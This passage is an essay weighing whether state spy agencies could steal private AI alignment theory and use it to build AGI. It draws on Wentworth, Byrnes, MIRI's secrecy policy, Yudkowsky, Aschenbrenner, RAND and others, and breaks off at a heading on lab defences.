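# Would Spy Agencies Steal Unpublished AI Safety Research and Use It to Build AGI?

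## The question and the five steps it depends on

Some researchers who work on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe keep part of their work private. They fear that a good theory of how intelligence works could help someone build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knows how to control it. AGI is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. One version of this fear is that a government's intelligence service could steal the private work and the government's engineers could use it to build AGI.

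Suppose a theorist who works mostly alone has several years of notes on how intelligent agents form a picture of the world and choose plans. The notes contain definitions, half-finished proofs and a few guesses about what sort of system would learn well. They are stored in an ordinary cloud account, and four friends have read them. The theorist has no laboratory or security staff, and wants to know whether a spy agency could turn the notes into AGI. If so, they should probably come off the internet tonight; otherwise, keeping them secret would deprive the theorist of collaborators, criticism and perhaps a salary without any benefit.

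The theorist is invented, but real researchers have faced the same predicament. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began to keep new research private by default. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) described the general aims of that research but said that MIRI would not distribute the technical details anytime soon. MIRI had been cautious even before this policy. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that the group had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Salamon said it involved a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

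### Who and what the question is about

People have used the term AGI for almost thirty years without agreeing on what it means. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace a human mind in almost any operation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define it as AI that performs at or above the human level on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% of the way there and GPT-5 at 57%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

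The scores matter here, though the exact percentages matter little. If AGI arrives by degrees, a government that wants it starts from the models it already has or can download, so the useful question is how much a stolen theory would add to them.

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. Its central part is alignment research, which concerns what a system tends to do with its abilities. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety. A single result can count as both, because safety research is defined by its purpose and capabilities research by its effect. For example, work meant to make a system follow instructions more faithfully may also turn it into a product customers will pay for.

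A state actor is an intelligence service, a military or any other body that acts for a government, including contractors and hackers under its direction. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, compares a standard operation by a leading state service to the work of a hundred specialists over a year, with a budget of up to $10 million. It estimates that the most capable states can mount more than a hundred of these a year. For the handful of targets that such states want most, the comparison is a thousand specialists working for several years with up to $1 billion. A theorist with a cloud account could hardly hold out against either kind of operation, but it is less clear whether a state would use one on a theorist.

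### What a thief can take

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well, and the final values encode what the model can do. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server". A thief who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model on the first day, without doing any research, and can begin to retrain it. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, adds that the thief could remove the model's safeguards or, if the company had not yet released the model, use it to speed up the thief's own AI research. But Banerjee also thinks that the file reveals little about how the model was made beyond its architecture.

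Algorithmic secrets are a company's private knowledge of how to train better AI systems, such as a new architecture, a method of cleaning data, or a trick that makes a training run cheaper. They are very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who call them "algorithmic insights", cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these secrets fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others could be explained in a phone call. To get a working AI system from a stolen secret, the thief still needs chips, data and engineers, and has to wait for a training run to finish.

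In exchange, the thief gets something that stays useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Someone who had stolen RLHF before its inventors published it would not have gained a model, but could have used the method to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

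Unpublished theory consists of ideas, proofs and notes about how intelligence or alignment works that their authors have not made public. A thief who steals it gets documents to read, but no model and usually no instructions for building one. Somebody must still understand the notes, judge whether they are right, think of a system that would use them, and test whether that system beats what engineers already have. Much of the material may be wrong, and the author may not know which parts.

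Like algorithmic secrets, theory spreads easily, because people can pass on an idea in conversation even if the servers are secure. RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight, from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, includes any know-how that could meaningfully speed up AI progress in someone else's hands. Whether the theorist's notes could do that is the question in dispute, and nobody can tell in advance.

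Most public debate is about weights and algorithmic secrets. Aschenbrenner calls these the "two key assets" to protect and does not list theory. The policy literature has a similar focus. RAND began with the report *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024 and turned to algorithmic insights two years later. This emphasis makes sense because companies own these assets, have spent billions of dollars on them and employ people to guard them. A government that wants a frontier model would sensibly start with the firms that have one. No one can put a price on the theorist's notes, and if they leaked, the theorist might never find out. Direct evidence on stolen safety theory is therefore thin, and judging the risk means reasoning from thefts of other things.

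### Why a theory of safety might help build AGI

Much practical safety research would do little to help a thief build AGI, just as studying brakes does not teach an engineer to build engines. The thief would mostly learn better ways to keep a machine under control.

The most theoretical alignment research is different because of the questions theorists ask. To be sure that a system will pursue the goal its makers intended, they want to know how the system represents the world, what it means for a machine to have a goal, how the machine picks actions that serve the goal, and what happens to the goal when the machine learns or changes itself. If somebody answered those questions precisely enough to write the answers down as mathematics, they would have described in outline how a mind works, and an engineer could use that description as a partial specification for building one.

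MIRI's research shows how close the two can come. In one long-standing strand, on what they call embedded agency, its researchers try to formally describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world and has to reason about itself. In another, which Soares announced in 2018 without giving details, they looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's models by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce error. Soares wanted a replacement that was as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to understand and steer. Such a method would interest anyone who builds AI, whatever its inventors had wanted it for.

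There are reasons to doubt that this research would interest spy agencies soon. Soares was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or use of computing power, expected most outsiders to find the work of academic interest only, and said the new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures from other pictures anytime soon. Soares also argued that evolution produced human minds with no model guiding it, so enough trial and error might produce AGI without anyone understanding it. On that view, theory is needed far more to aim an AGI at a goal than to build one, and a thief who wanted only to build AGI would not need it. Theory could still help someone build AGI sooner or with fewer chips, even if brute force would eventually have worked.

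How much a thief gains therefore depends on which safety research they take. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an online essay in favour of publishing alignment methods, concedes that alignment and capability lie on a spectrum. Tools for inspecting a model's workings and tests of its behaviour sit near the safe end because they offer little help in building a more powerful system. RLHF, which began as safety research, improves both alignment and capability. The essay discusses methods that already work. A general theory of agents is harder to place on the spectrum because it could contribute a lot to capabilities, but nobody has yet seen it do so.

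### The five steps

For the theorist's fear to come true, all of the following must happen:

1. A state actor notices the work, or at least the person who is doing it.
2. It obtains the work, whether by hacking, by surveillance or through someone who has read it.
3. Somebody on its side sees what the work is good for.
4. The state builds a system with it.
5. The result changes who gets AGI, when they get it, or how safe it is.

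The order of the steps can vary a little. An agency that collects private documents in bulk may hold the theorist's notes for years before anyone there notices the theorist, and it's possible no one ever will. The thief and the builder can also be different parties. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief without the chips or the engineers to use an insight could still sell it or pass it on to someone who has them.

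Recognising that the work is valuable is a separate step, and it is easy to overlook. An analyst who can identify a missile design may learn nothing from forty pages on self-referential reasoning, and the theorist's friends who could explain them do not work for the agency. The last step requires a comparison with what would have happened without the theft. If the government would have built the same system in the same year anyway, the theft made no difference to the world. The theft could even do some good, because a stolen safety theory might make the thief's system safer.

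Since every step has to happen, the chance of the whole is a product:

P(all five) = P(notice) × P(obtain, given notice) × P(see value, given both) × P(build, given all three) × P(change the outcome, given all four)

If each of these probabilities were 50%, their product would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. If each were 10%, it would be 1 in 100,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who differ modestly about each step can reach very different estimates of the threat.

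The arithmetic is also easy to misuse. Estimating each step's probability means assuming that the earlier steps have happened. A state that notices alignment theory probably employs people who can read it, and may well own the chips to try it out, so guessing five small numbers separately and multiplying them gives too low a result. Even a low probability matters to the theorist's decision, because the outcome is AGI in the hands of a government that may be unable to control it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that is worth some inconvenience, but how much depends on the drawbacks of secrecy and on whether it would keep a spy out at all.

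The later sections test these steps against evidence from AI companies, the history of espionage and research on how people use stolen knowledge. People hold three views on the question. Some discount the threat. The researcher John Wentworth, for example, argued in 2022 that most theorists need not worry because almost nobody tries to use obscure theory. Others take the threat seriously. They argue that a theory good enough to align AGI would be good enough to help build it, and that a government might look for such a theory. A third group doubts that the theft would do much harm, since a state that is going to build AGI anyway may be less dangerous if it has the best available ideas about safety.

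## Why John Wentworth discounts the threat

John Wentworth is an alignment theorist who studies abstraction, or how a mind can describe something as complicated as a box of gas with a few numbers and lose almost nothing it needs. He agrees that trying to understand intelligence for alignment also produces ideas for building more capable AI. In a 2022 essay on how secretive alignment researchers should be about their work, he accepts that some of it could be dangerous but argues that spies are a poor reason for most theorists to hide it.

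### Why almost nobody uses obscure theory

Wentworth starts from what he calls the Nobody Cares model, the view that obscure theory stays private in practice because almost no one tries to use it. He says that the median paper gets about zero citations from anyone but its authors, that most people who cite a paper have not read all of it, and that the median number of people who make any effort to use a paper is zero. These are rules of thumb, but few academics would find them surprising.

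He also says that the typical idea has a reproduction rate below one, as if it were a disease that is dying out. Suppose that each person who takes an idea seriously passes it on to R others on average, and that n people have it to begin with. If R is below one, the expected number of people who ever take it up is

n + nR + nR² + … = n / (1 − R)

Four friends have read the notes of the theorist from the previous section. If R is 0.5, the notes will eventually have eight readers in total, and if R is 0.9, they will have forty. Once R reaches one, the total has no limit. Wentworth says only that R is less than one, so these figures are illustrative, but they show why he thinks privacy is easy, since even work that a theorist leaves in plain view will reach only a few people.

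Engineers have a good reason to ignore theory, which Wentworth calls the theory-practice gap, meaning the work needed to turn a theoretical idea into a system that works. Most ideas that sound good to intelligent people do very little when someone tries them. Those that do work usually take at least months of effort, often require another insight, and may depend on a component that nobody has built yet. Machine learning has an unusually large number of clever ideas that fail, so its practitioners wait for evidence. In a separate online debate about publishing, an AI researcher similarly argued that high-level ideas are easy to come by, that everyone in the field is busy promoting their own, and that the valuable thing is knowing which ones are correct.

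The gap slows down anyone who tries to apply a theory and discourages people from trying. That discouragement disappears once someone produces what Wentworth calls a "flashy demo", a striking demonstration that the idea works. A big reputation can have the same effect, because people will read a famous researcher's theory before anyone has shown it is useful.

Wentworth therefore tells theorists not to worry much about privacy if they publish no striking demonstrations, are not well known outside alignment research, and are not working on something that would immediately or directly advance capabilities by a lot. The theorist with the cloud account easily meets the first two conditions, but will find it harder to judge whether the notes would advance capabilities.

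### What changes when someone is looking

Some results are too useful for obscurity to protect. If a theorist found a small change to the training procedure that made models noticeably better on the first try, even a handful of readers would be too many, since one of them might test it, see the improvement and show it to everybody. Wentworth proposes the "Keep It To Yourself" model for such work, under which the theorist should not publish the result and perhaps should not tell anyone.

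Wentworth writes that it would not be a big problem if government surveillance saw his Google Docs, because spy agencies presumably don't publish what they steal. He worries that this kind of result will spread through the industry and speed up everyone's progress a little, which a copy in a classified archive doesn't do.

Wentworth considers intelligence services under what he calls the "Active Adversary" model, in which someone deliberately tries to obtain particular private work. He gives several reasons to expect that few theorists will ever have such an adversary. A theorist has nothing to defend against until somebody at an agency pays attention to the work. In 2022 Wentworth doubted that any spy agency had a world-class machine-learning laboratory, and he thought that even an agency with one would ignore most theory, as other engineers do. Spying also costs money, and he presumed that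 an ordinary theorist's work would not be worth paying a human to examine. He expected agencies to notice what everyone else notices, such as demonstrations and reputations.

The point about cost is persuasive for a targeted operation, since no sensible official would spend up to $10 million, RAND's figure for a standard state operation, on an unknown person's notes. It is less persuasive for bulk collection, because an agency that copies the contents of a whole cloud service gets the notes too, and a language model can now do the first reading that Wentworth assumed would take a person's time.

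The point that thieves don't publish also has a limit, which Wentworth recognises. It explains why a theft would not speed up the whole industry, but a government that wanted to build AGI in secret would not need to publish anything. He says that theorists should worry about spies if their research would speed up capabilities so dramatically that a government agency could develop dangerous AGI itself. He therefore reserves extreme secrecy for cases that meet both of these conditions:

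1. An adversary is plausibly likely to pay attention.
2. The research might allow immediate, direct and very large gains in capability, without any significant theory-practice gap.

He hopes that such cases will be rare. Of the five steps that a harmful theft requires, his conditions mainly concern whether a state notices the work and whether it can build something with it. He hardly relies on the documents being hard to obtain. His argument could still hold if agencies were proven able to read any cloud account, but it would be seriously weakened if they began to take an interest in alignment theory.

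The second condition may be too strict. Months of uncertain work are enough to put off an engineer who has other things to try, but a government that badly wanted AGI could pay a team to spend years on a promising theory. A theory-practice gap of three years would normally count as significant, so Wentworth's rule would not call for extreme secrecy, but such a government might still benefit from stealing the research. However, the longer the work takes, the more likely someone else will publish the same idea or find a better one first, which supports Wentworth's view.

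Wentworth says that in general he does not much trust his own judgment on security matters, declines to advise anyone on how to keep out a spy agency, and asks readers to argue with him. He admits that obscurity provides little "defence in depth", meaning that if it fails there is no second barrier. He thinks theorists should not share everything with their colleagues in alignment, because nobody can reliably tell a safe program from a dangerous one, and people who worry about AI run unfamiliar code as casually as anyone else. He does trust them somewhat more to keep an idea from spreading in public, because a leak would ruin their reputation.

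### Readers who know what they want

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the essay that Wentworth was worrying about the wrong readers. Byrnes was concerned mainly about pioneers, the few people who work on the next big idea long before it arrives, look for important insights where others don't, and can recognise them. He did not much care about the many ordinary practitioners who follow whatever is fashionable.

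Byrnes offered an analogy, which he called far from perfect. Suppose the fastest vehicle in the world is a train, and the newspapers are full of a competitor's plans for a faster one. Someone who is trying to build the first rocket, and is stuck for lack of better heat-resistant tiles, will ignore the news about trains and study the obscure literature on tiles. A pioneer in AI might likewise read obscure work on agency. Ideally, Byrnes wrote, a researcher would work out the entire path to AGI, tell nobody, and withhold everything on that path. He conceded that this would be difficult.

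The formula above doesn't apply to pioneers, because they don't depend on a chain of readers to bring them an idea. Even if R were close to zero, a pioneer could still find the work by searching for it.

In his reply, Wentworth considered some defences and found none good enough. He wondered how a pioneer would find work that hardly spread, then noted that so little technical research on abstraction existed that anyone looking for it could plausibly come across his. He suggested that people who found it on an alignment forum would also learn about the dangers of AI, but admitted that some would build AGI carelessly anyway. Byrnes added that he read the AI researcher Yann LeCun for insights while ignoring LeCun's views on alignment, and imagined that others read Byrnes the same way. Finally, Wentworth considered whether a pioneer could recognise a useful theory without a demonstration, and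 thought a few days' attention would be enough.

Wentworth changed his mind, writing that he was "basically convinced" he should be thinking about this scenario, and began to wonder whether he could recruit the pioneers who found his work. He still did not worry about spy agencies, though he did not explain why. Presumably he thought that pioneers have an advantage because they know what to look for, and that intelligence officers don't know this. If so, his reasoning overlooks the possibility that a pioneer works for the government and tells an intelligence officer what to get, in which case the officer would not need to understand the theory.

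### What happens if the research succeeds

Another commenter accepted that Wentworth's two conditions would seldom hold, but predicted that they would hold at the worst possible moment. The commenter argued that most useful research is incremental, so a researcher following the Nobody Cares model would see no obvious danger in 95% of new work and would publish it. One day a new insight would combine with the published work into something that would clearly make AI much more capable. The researcher would keep that insight secret, but 95% of what a rival needed would already be public, and another researcher might supply the rest without realising what it completed.

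The commenter added that, at about the same time, the successful researchers would have to persuade AI companies or governments to use their solution. They would probably need demonstrations to do that, and outsiders would then start going through their old work. So both conditions would be false for years and then become true together, when it was too late to take anything back.

The objection is about published research, but it also applies to private notes. The theorist might leave early ideas in an ordinary cloud account for years because they seem unimportant. Tightening security after a breakthrough would not erase copies an agency had already made.

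Wentworth disagreed with two parts of this. First, he did not expect the researchers to need a company or a government to implement their solution, because he thought aligning AGI requires such a detailed understanding of intelligence that any team able to do it could very easily build AGI itself. Second, he thought publication would help rivals much less than the commenter feared. He guessed that publishing 95% of the insights needed for some result would reduce the average time before anyone outside his circle implemented it by perhaps 10%. Publishing all of them, but no striking demonstration, would reduce it by perhaps 20%.

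Wentworth guessed that if others would otherwise have needed ten years, they would need nine after the partial publication and eight after the full one. He compared the partial case to a software library that is 95% complete. Nobody uses it, and a programmer who wants the same function will probably start from scratch. Even the finished library will attract few users if no one shows them what it can do.

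These guesses are averages over a world in which most people never notice the work. A government that has stolen the notes, understood them and assigned engineers to them could save much more than 20%. But theft, unlike publication, would give the insights to only one party. Wentworth's figures therefore can't be applied directly to theft, which could have a larger or smaller effect. Even if the figures did apply, saving a year or two might decide which country had AGI first.

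Wentworth's claim about what alignment requires also gives one reason to worry more about theft. If a team that can solve alignment can very easily build AGI, its complete notes would be unusually valuable to a thief. He conceded a version of this point, writing that his work is most likely to matter for capabilities in the cases where it is useful for alignment, so those are also the cases where he would be most likely to regret publishing it.

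Wentworth had already written in the essay that a theorist who relies on obscurity has to stay obscure, at least until it is clear that the earlier work was harmless. Becoming famous or showing off impressive systems later would draw attention to everything the theorist wrote before. He took some comfort because he expected that, in the vast majority of cases, the early work would turn out not to have been particularly important for capabilities. One reader thought the approach defeated itself, because work that nobody notices can't do much for alignment either.

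A third commenter, who had considered going "full paranoid mode" and mostly decided against it, agreed that government spies were an unlikely threat but could imagine an exception. If MIRI built a prototype of a safe AGI, perhaps on different principles from its rivals' systems, an adversary with AI to help might find it worthwhile to search old blog posts. The commenter worried more about ideas spreading slowly through a growing research community, and thought that early alignment researchers contributed to disaster in a significant minority of possible futures. The commenter still advised most of these researchers to work in the open. Private work makes it harder to collaborate, recruit good people and earn a living, and the commenter thought the most likely disaster was a company or government building AGI without an adequate alignment solution.

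A successful prototype would narrow the gap between theory and practice as well as attract attention. In *The Plan*, an earlier account of his research programme, Wentworth expects the gap to be very hard to cross only the first few times. His example is the field-effect transistor, an electronic switch that engineers struggled to get working. Once one worked, other solid-state devices became much easier to invent, with little further change to the theory. If alignment theory follows the same pattern, old notes could become more useful to a thief soon after the first system built on them succeeds, even if the notes haven't changed.

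### Open papers and unlikely secrets

*lc's shortform*, a running series of short posts, offers another argument for discounting spies. Its pseudonymous author, lc, runs a company that sells security software to large enterprises. lc observes that AI researchers seldom learn from one another by hacking, and far more often read papers that others intentionally put online. As far as lc knows, stolen trade secrets are not a significant source of the basic insights behind more capable AI, and lc does not expect that to change on its own as AGI gets closer.

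On this view, tighter security across the field would be a waste of time for now, especially at alignment organisations, which lc hopes produce only "a fraction of a fraction" of the relevant capabilities research. The opinion carries some weight because lc wanted tighter security to be worthwhile. They find the combination of security and alignment fascinating, and a need for it would have made their expertise more valuable. They also admit they could be missing something critical.

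This evidence calls for caution for two reasons. First, if a spy agency stole an insight and used it well, a security professional in private business would probably not hear of it. Second, lc describes a field that learns mostly from open papers, but the leading AI companies now keep many of their most valuable training methods secret. This secrecy gives spies more reason than before to break into companies. It adds less to the value of a lone theorist's notes, and might even draw spies away from them.

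A discussion beneath lc's comment is relevant to Wentworth's doubt that any agency had a world-class laboratory. One participant said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, mostly applies technology from companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its own innovations are in handling enormous amounts of data and meeting unusual security requirements. Another replied that the NSA had long made mathematical discoveries in cryptography without sharing them, and that it considers itself the leading employer of mathematicians in the country. If those mathematicians had made a breakthrough relevant to AI, the NSA would probably have classified it.

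Neither participant offered evidence about the NSA's current work on AI. But the reply exposes a weakness in Wentworth's reasoning, because an agency does not need a machine-learning laboratory to understand a proof. A mathematician who had never trained a model might follow the theorist's notes better than a machine-learning engineer. Wentworth's doubt is more relevant to the later step of turning the proof into a working system.

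A commenter in another discussion, about whether donors should support researchers who keep their results secret, gave a different reason for doubt. Many people in AI say they have important secrets, and many of them have somewhat impressive achievements, but these fall far short of what would convince an outsider that they could produce AGI. The commenter concluded that, without further evidence, outsiders should put the chance that any particular researcher's secrets would produce AGI at about zero.

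Suppose a thousand researchers each believe they hold a key to AGI, and at most one of them is right. Before looking at any evidence, an intelligence service should give each of them at most a one in a thousand chance of being right. At $10 million per operation, stealing all their notes would cost $10 billion, and the service would then have to work out which notes, if any, were right. These numbers are invented, but a real service would face the same difficulty. So would the theorist, whose confidence in the notes is poor evidence if the other 999 feel just as confident.

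The commenter listed ways researchers could show they had something without giving it away. They could demonstrate what it does, let a third party evaluate it in confidence, or do public work that is impressive in the same way as the claimed secret. Wentworth expects demonstrations and impressive public work to attract spies. A confidential evaluation is less conspicuous, but another person learns the secret. Researchers who need to convince a funder may therefore have to give up some of the obscurity that protects them.

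### Wentworth's work since 2022

Wentworth has continued to publish his theory. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) describes several years of results and the problems he wants to tackle next, and does not discuss spies or secrecy. This is consistent with his earlier advice, though it is stronger evidence of his sincerity than of the size of the threat.

Wentworth's gas example illustrates what a thief would find in this sort of work. Molecules in a box constantly collide, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about how fast they are moving. Soon, the only initial information that still helps an observer predict the gas is the quantities that stay the same, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. A human, an alien and a superintelligent machine would all rely on the same few numbers. Wentworth has generalised part of this into the Telephone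 Theorem, under which information that travels a long way through a system, in space or time, must be approximately conserved.

If many minds arrive at the same abstractions for reasons like this, a researcher might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and direct the system towards a goal stated in those terms. This is roughly what Wentworth hopes to do. But the theorem does not contain a model architecture or a training method for an engineer at a spy agency to use. Wentworth says he still does not know which ways of representing such information are natural, or how to efficiently work out the laws that large-scale descriptions follow. He calls the question of how trained networks come to represent the structure of their environment "wide open".

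Informed readers also disagree about how much he has achieved. One, commenting on the update, suspected that the theory was overly simple and "probably basically useless". An intelligence analyst without years of background in the subject would have little hope of settling that disagreement, and a government would want it settled before assigning a team to the work.

In the same update, though, Wentworth gives a reason to think that a government trying to build AGI would want to steal his theory if he completed it. He argues that engineering tends to work well where people already have a solid understanding of the foundations, and that brute-force trial and error usually works badly unless theory has first narrowed the search. Soares, by contrast, thought that enough trial and error might produce AGI without anyone understanding it.

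## Why others take the threat seriously

Wentworth asks who would bother to read an obscure theorist. People who take the threat seriously usually imagine a different case, in which a project is close to AGI and a government knows it. They ask how far that government would go to get the project's work, and what it would do with the work.

### A project that Russian intelligence must not rob

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what an AGI project would need before someone who cared about the common good should join it. MIRI published it in 2022. Yudkowsky answered that the project would need trustworthy leaders, a real commitment to the common good, a technical head who understands how hard alignment is, and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less careful rivals.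 It would also need strong operational security and what he calls research closure.

Research closure is an organisation's ability to keep ideas and code within a trusted group rather than publishing them by default. Closure is adequate when everyone on the project agrees with the secrecy and people learn only what they need for their own work. If it is weak, staff may still hold back a discovery, but a colleague will always object that somebody else will publish something similar in six months.

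For Yudkowsky, strong operational security means preventing a thief, such as Russian intelligence, from stealing the project's code or enough information to recreate it within about a year. At his lowest grade, a project only stops strangers from wandering through the building. At the next, it encrypts its files, and "your little brother cannot steal the IP". An adequate project screens all its staff the way governments screen people for secret work, and keeps the AGI's code in a guarded room on computers with no outside connection. Even this standard requires only that a major government be unable to take the code silently as a matter of routine, and a government that made a special effort might still succeed.

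Yudkowsky thought these precautions necessary because he expected a dangerous period of at least a year when the project would have an AGI but could not yet trust it with even the limited task of stopping anyone else from destroying the world with another AGI. While the project spent that year on safety, a thief could remove the safety measures and run the system at full power. If several intelligence agencies had the code, he argued, at least one government would probably misjudge the danger, and each would fear the others.

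Yudkowsky also made a claim about leaked ideas, which is the part of the document closest to the theorist's fear. He expected that if a project was on course to build an AGI its makers could align, and its key ideas and design lessons leaked, somebody could then build an AGI that nobody could align, with a tenth of the labour and in less time.

Wentworth, by contrast, guessed that publishing every insight behind a result would cut only 20% off the wait before outsiders used it. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had data, and their guesses conflict less than they seem to. Wentworth's was an average for a world where hardly anyone notices the work, while Yudkowsky assumed that the project had nearly succeeded and that someone capable already had its ideas.

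### What MIRI kept private, and why

Yudkowsky wrote his list a year before MIRI announced its policy of keeping research "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares explained that most results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* that MIRI was the first research group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment would be useful if only because others could see how it turned out.

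When Soares explained why MIRI kept its research private, he did not mention spies. Several of his reasons had nothing to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time it could spend coming up with better ones. Soares compared MIRI's results to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

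Soares worried that safety research could also advance capabilities, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety theory like that would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. A safety theory of that kind might open new routes to AGI, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI was working on. The consequences of an insight may become clear only five or ten years later, so he favoured long delays before publication.

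This uncertainty also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. Many avoided an idea if they had not yet considered what it might do for capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. The policy let them have an idea before judging its dangers. MIRI also made exceptions. It agreed with one researcher who joined under the policy that the researcher's own work would stay public.

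All of this concerns what AI researchers might do with published work. Withholding the work does not stop someone who can already read MIRI's files.

The argument about spies came up in a 2021 online discussion of what it was like to work at MIRI. A former researcher recalled a rule against even asking colleagues what they were working on, and one reader thought this secrecy between colleagues was "nuts". Another commenter suggested that it might protect MIRI from spies. If a powerful intelligence agency learned that MIRI had an internal project likely to create AGI within one or two years, the commenter argued, the agency would hack or watch MIRI until it had all the secrets, so MIRI would need a high degree of secrecy if it planned to build AGI on its own. But the commenter doubted that MIRI could outpace a company like DeepMind, particularly if its researchers couldn't talk to each other.

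The prediction about the agency is plausible, but it depends on the agency believing AGI is near. Another participant in the discussion explained that a group might prepare anyway because, by the time it knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set up rules for keeping one.

MIRI's research did not reach that point. In 2022 a MIRI staff member, commenting on Yudkowsky's document, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. Some colleagues continued with older programmes, which the leadership thought were progressing too slowly to be ready before AGI. MIRI was also trying to share more of its thinking, partly because it had become less sure of the best way forward. The staff member did not announce a formal end to the policy but, like Wentworth, advised people with new alignment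 ideas to post them online.

### Why states would go after AI developers

In 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who studied AI policy, gave a fuller account of what states might want. They expected states to target organisations developing AGI for three reasons. First, AI might soon give a state military advantages, for example in hacking or propaganda. Second, the companies' inventions were worth a great deal of money, which is reason enough for industrial espionage. Third, a government might conclude that AGI would determine who held power in the world. Its military analysts could read the same arguments, in books and on the internet, that had persuaded people in AI safety.

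Ladish and Heim stressed that a state acts on what it believes. Officials may steal a system because they wrongly think it will give them an advantage. If they don't see the importance of AGI, they have less reason to look for it, but they may still break into the same companies to steal more ordinary products and come across AGI research there.

Aschenbrenner argues that spies would now gain more from stealing AI companies' methods than their model weights. The weights of GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods used to make it. The weights that need protecting are those of a future AGI, which do not exist yet, but the companies are already inventing the methods that will produce it. Because a stolen method stays useful from one model to the next, he thinks these methods need protection years before the weights do.

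Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms improve the efficiency of AI training by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times. At that rate, the same chips can do ten times as much after two years and a hundred times as much after four. He reasons that if American companies had secret methods that put them a few years ahead, stealing those methods could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he thinks American export controls perhaps tripled the cost of computing power for Chinese companies.

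Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which competed with leading American models on several tests while using about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly because of better methods. The example supports Aschenbrenner's view that methods can make up for a shortage of chips. But DeepSeek's engineers also developed methods of their own, so a theft may bring less of a lead than Aschenbrenner expects.

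Aschenbrenner thinks that people overlook these secrets because, until a few years before he wrote, AI companies published nearly everything, and that "too many smart people underrate espionage". State hackers have broken into phones knowing only the number, got inside a nuclear-weapons programme that had no connection to outside networks, and reconstructed information from faint signals that computers give off. Agencies also bribe, seduce and threaten employees, which gets less publicity. Yet at the AI companies he described, thousands of people could see the most important secrets, and some of them talked about their work at parties.

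In June 2024 he predicted that the companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right, since neither the thief nor the company would be likely to announce a theft. He also thought that the Chinese government had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and was holding back its most extreme methods. If so, he was warning mainly about what would happen once the government understood what AGI was worth.

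### Whether spies are already inside

Harris and Harris (2025) work at Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they write that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. They add that other powers probably have access too.

Harris and Harris spent a year on their study and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, and former hackers who had run operations for governments. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because spies were probably seeing everything it did. Harris and Harris also cite public reports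 of Chinese spying on American technology companies, including a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets.

The interviews are hard to weigh because the insiders are anonymous, and a reader can't tell whether each of them saw evidence of a theft or inferred one from poor security. The joke sounds like an inference. "Penetrated" could mean anything from one informant in an office to a copy of every file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, which casts some doubt on the claim that states did so regularly.

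But a lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove much either. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said that victims never detect most attacks by states. He cited a comparison of leaked NSA records with publicly known operations, which showed that most of the NSA's targets had never come to light. Ladish expected that states had already taken weights and important secrets from AI companies. Like Harris and Harris, he was making an informed guess, and the best evidence for it is the companies' poor defences.

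### How well the companies can defend themselves

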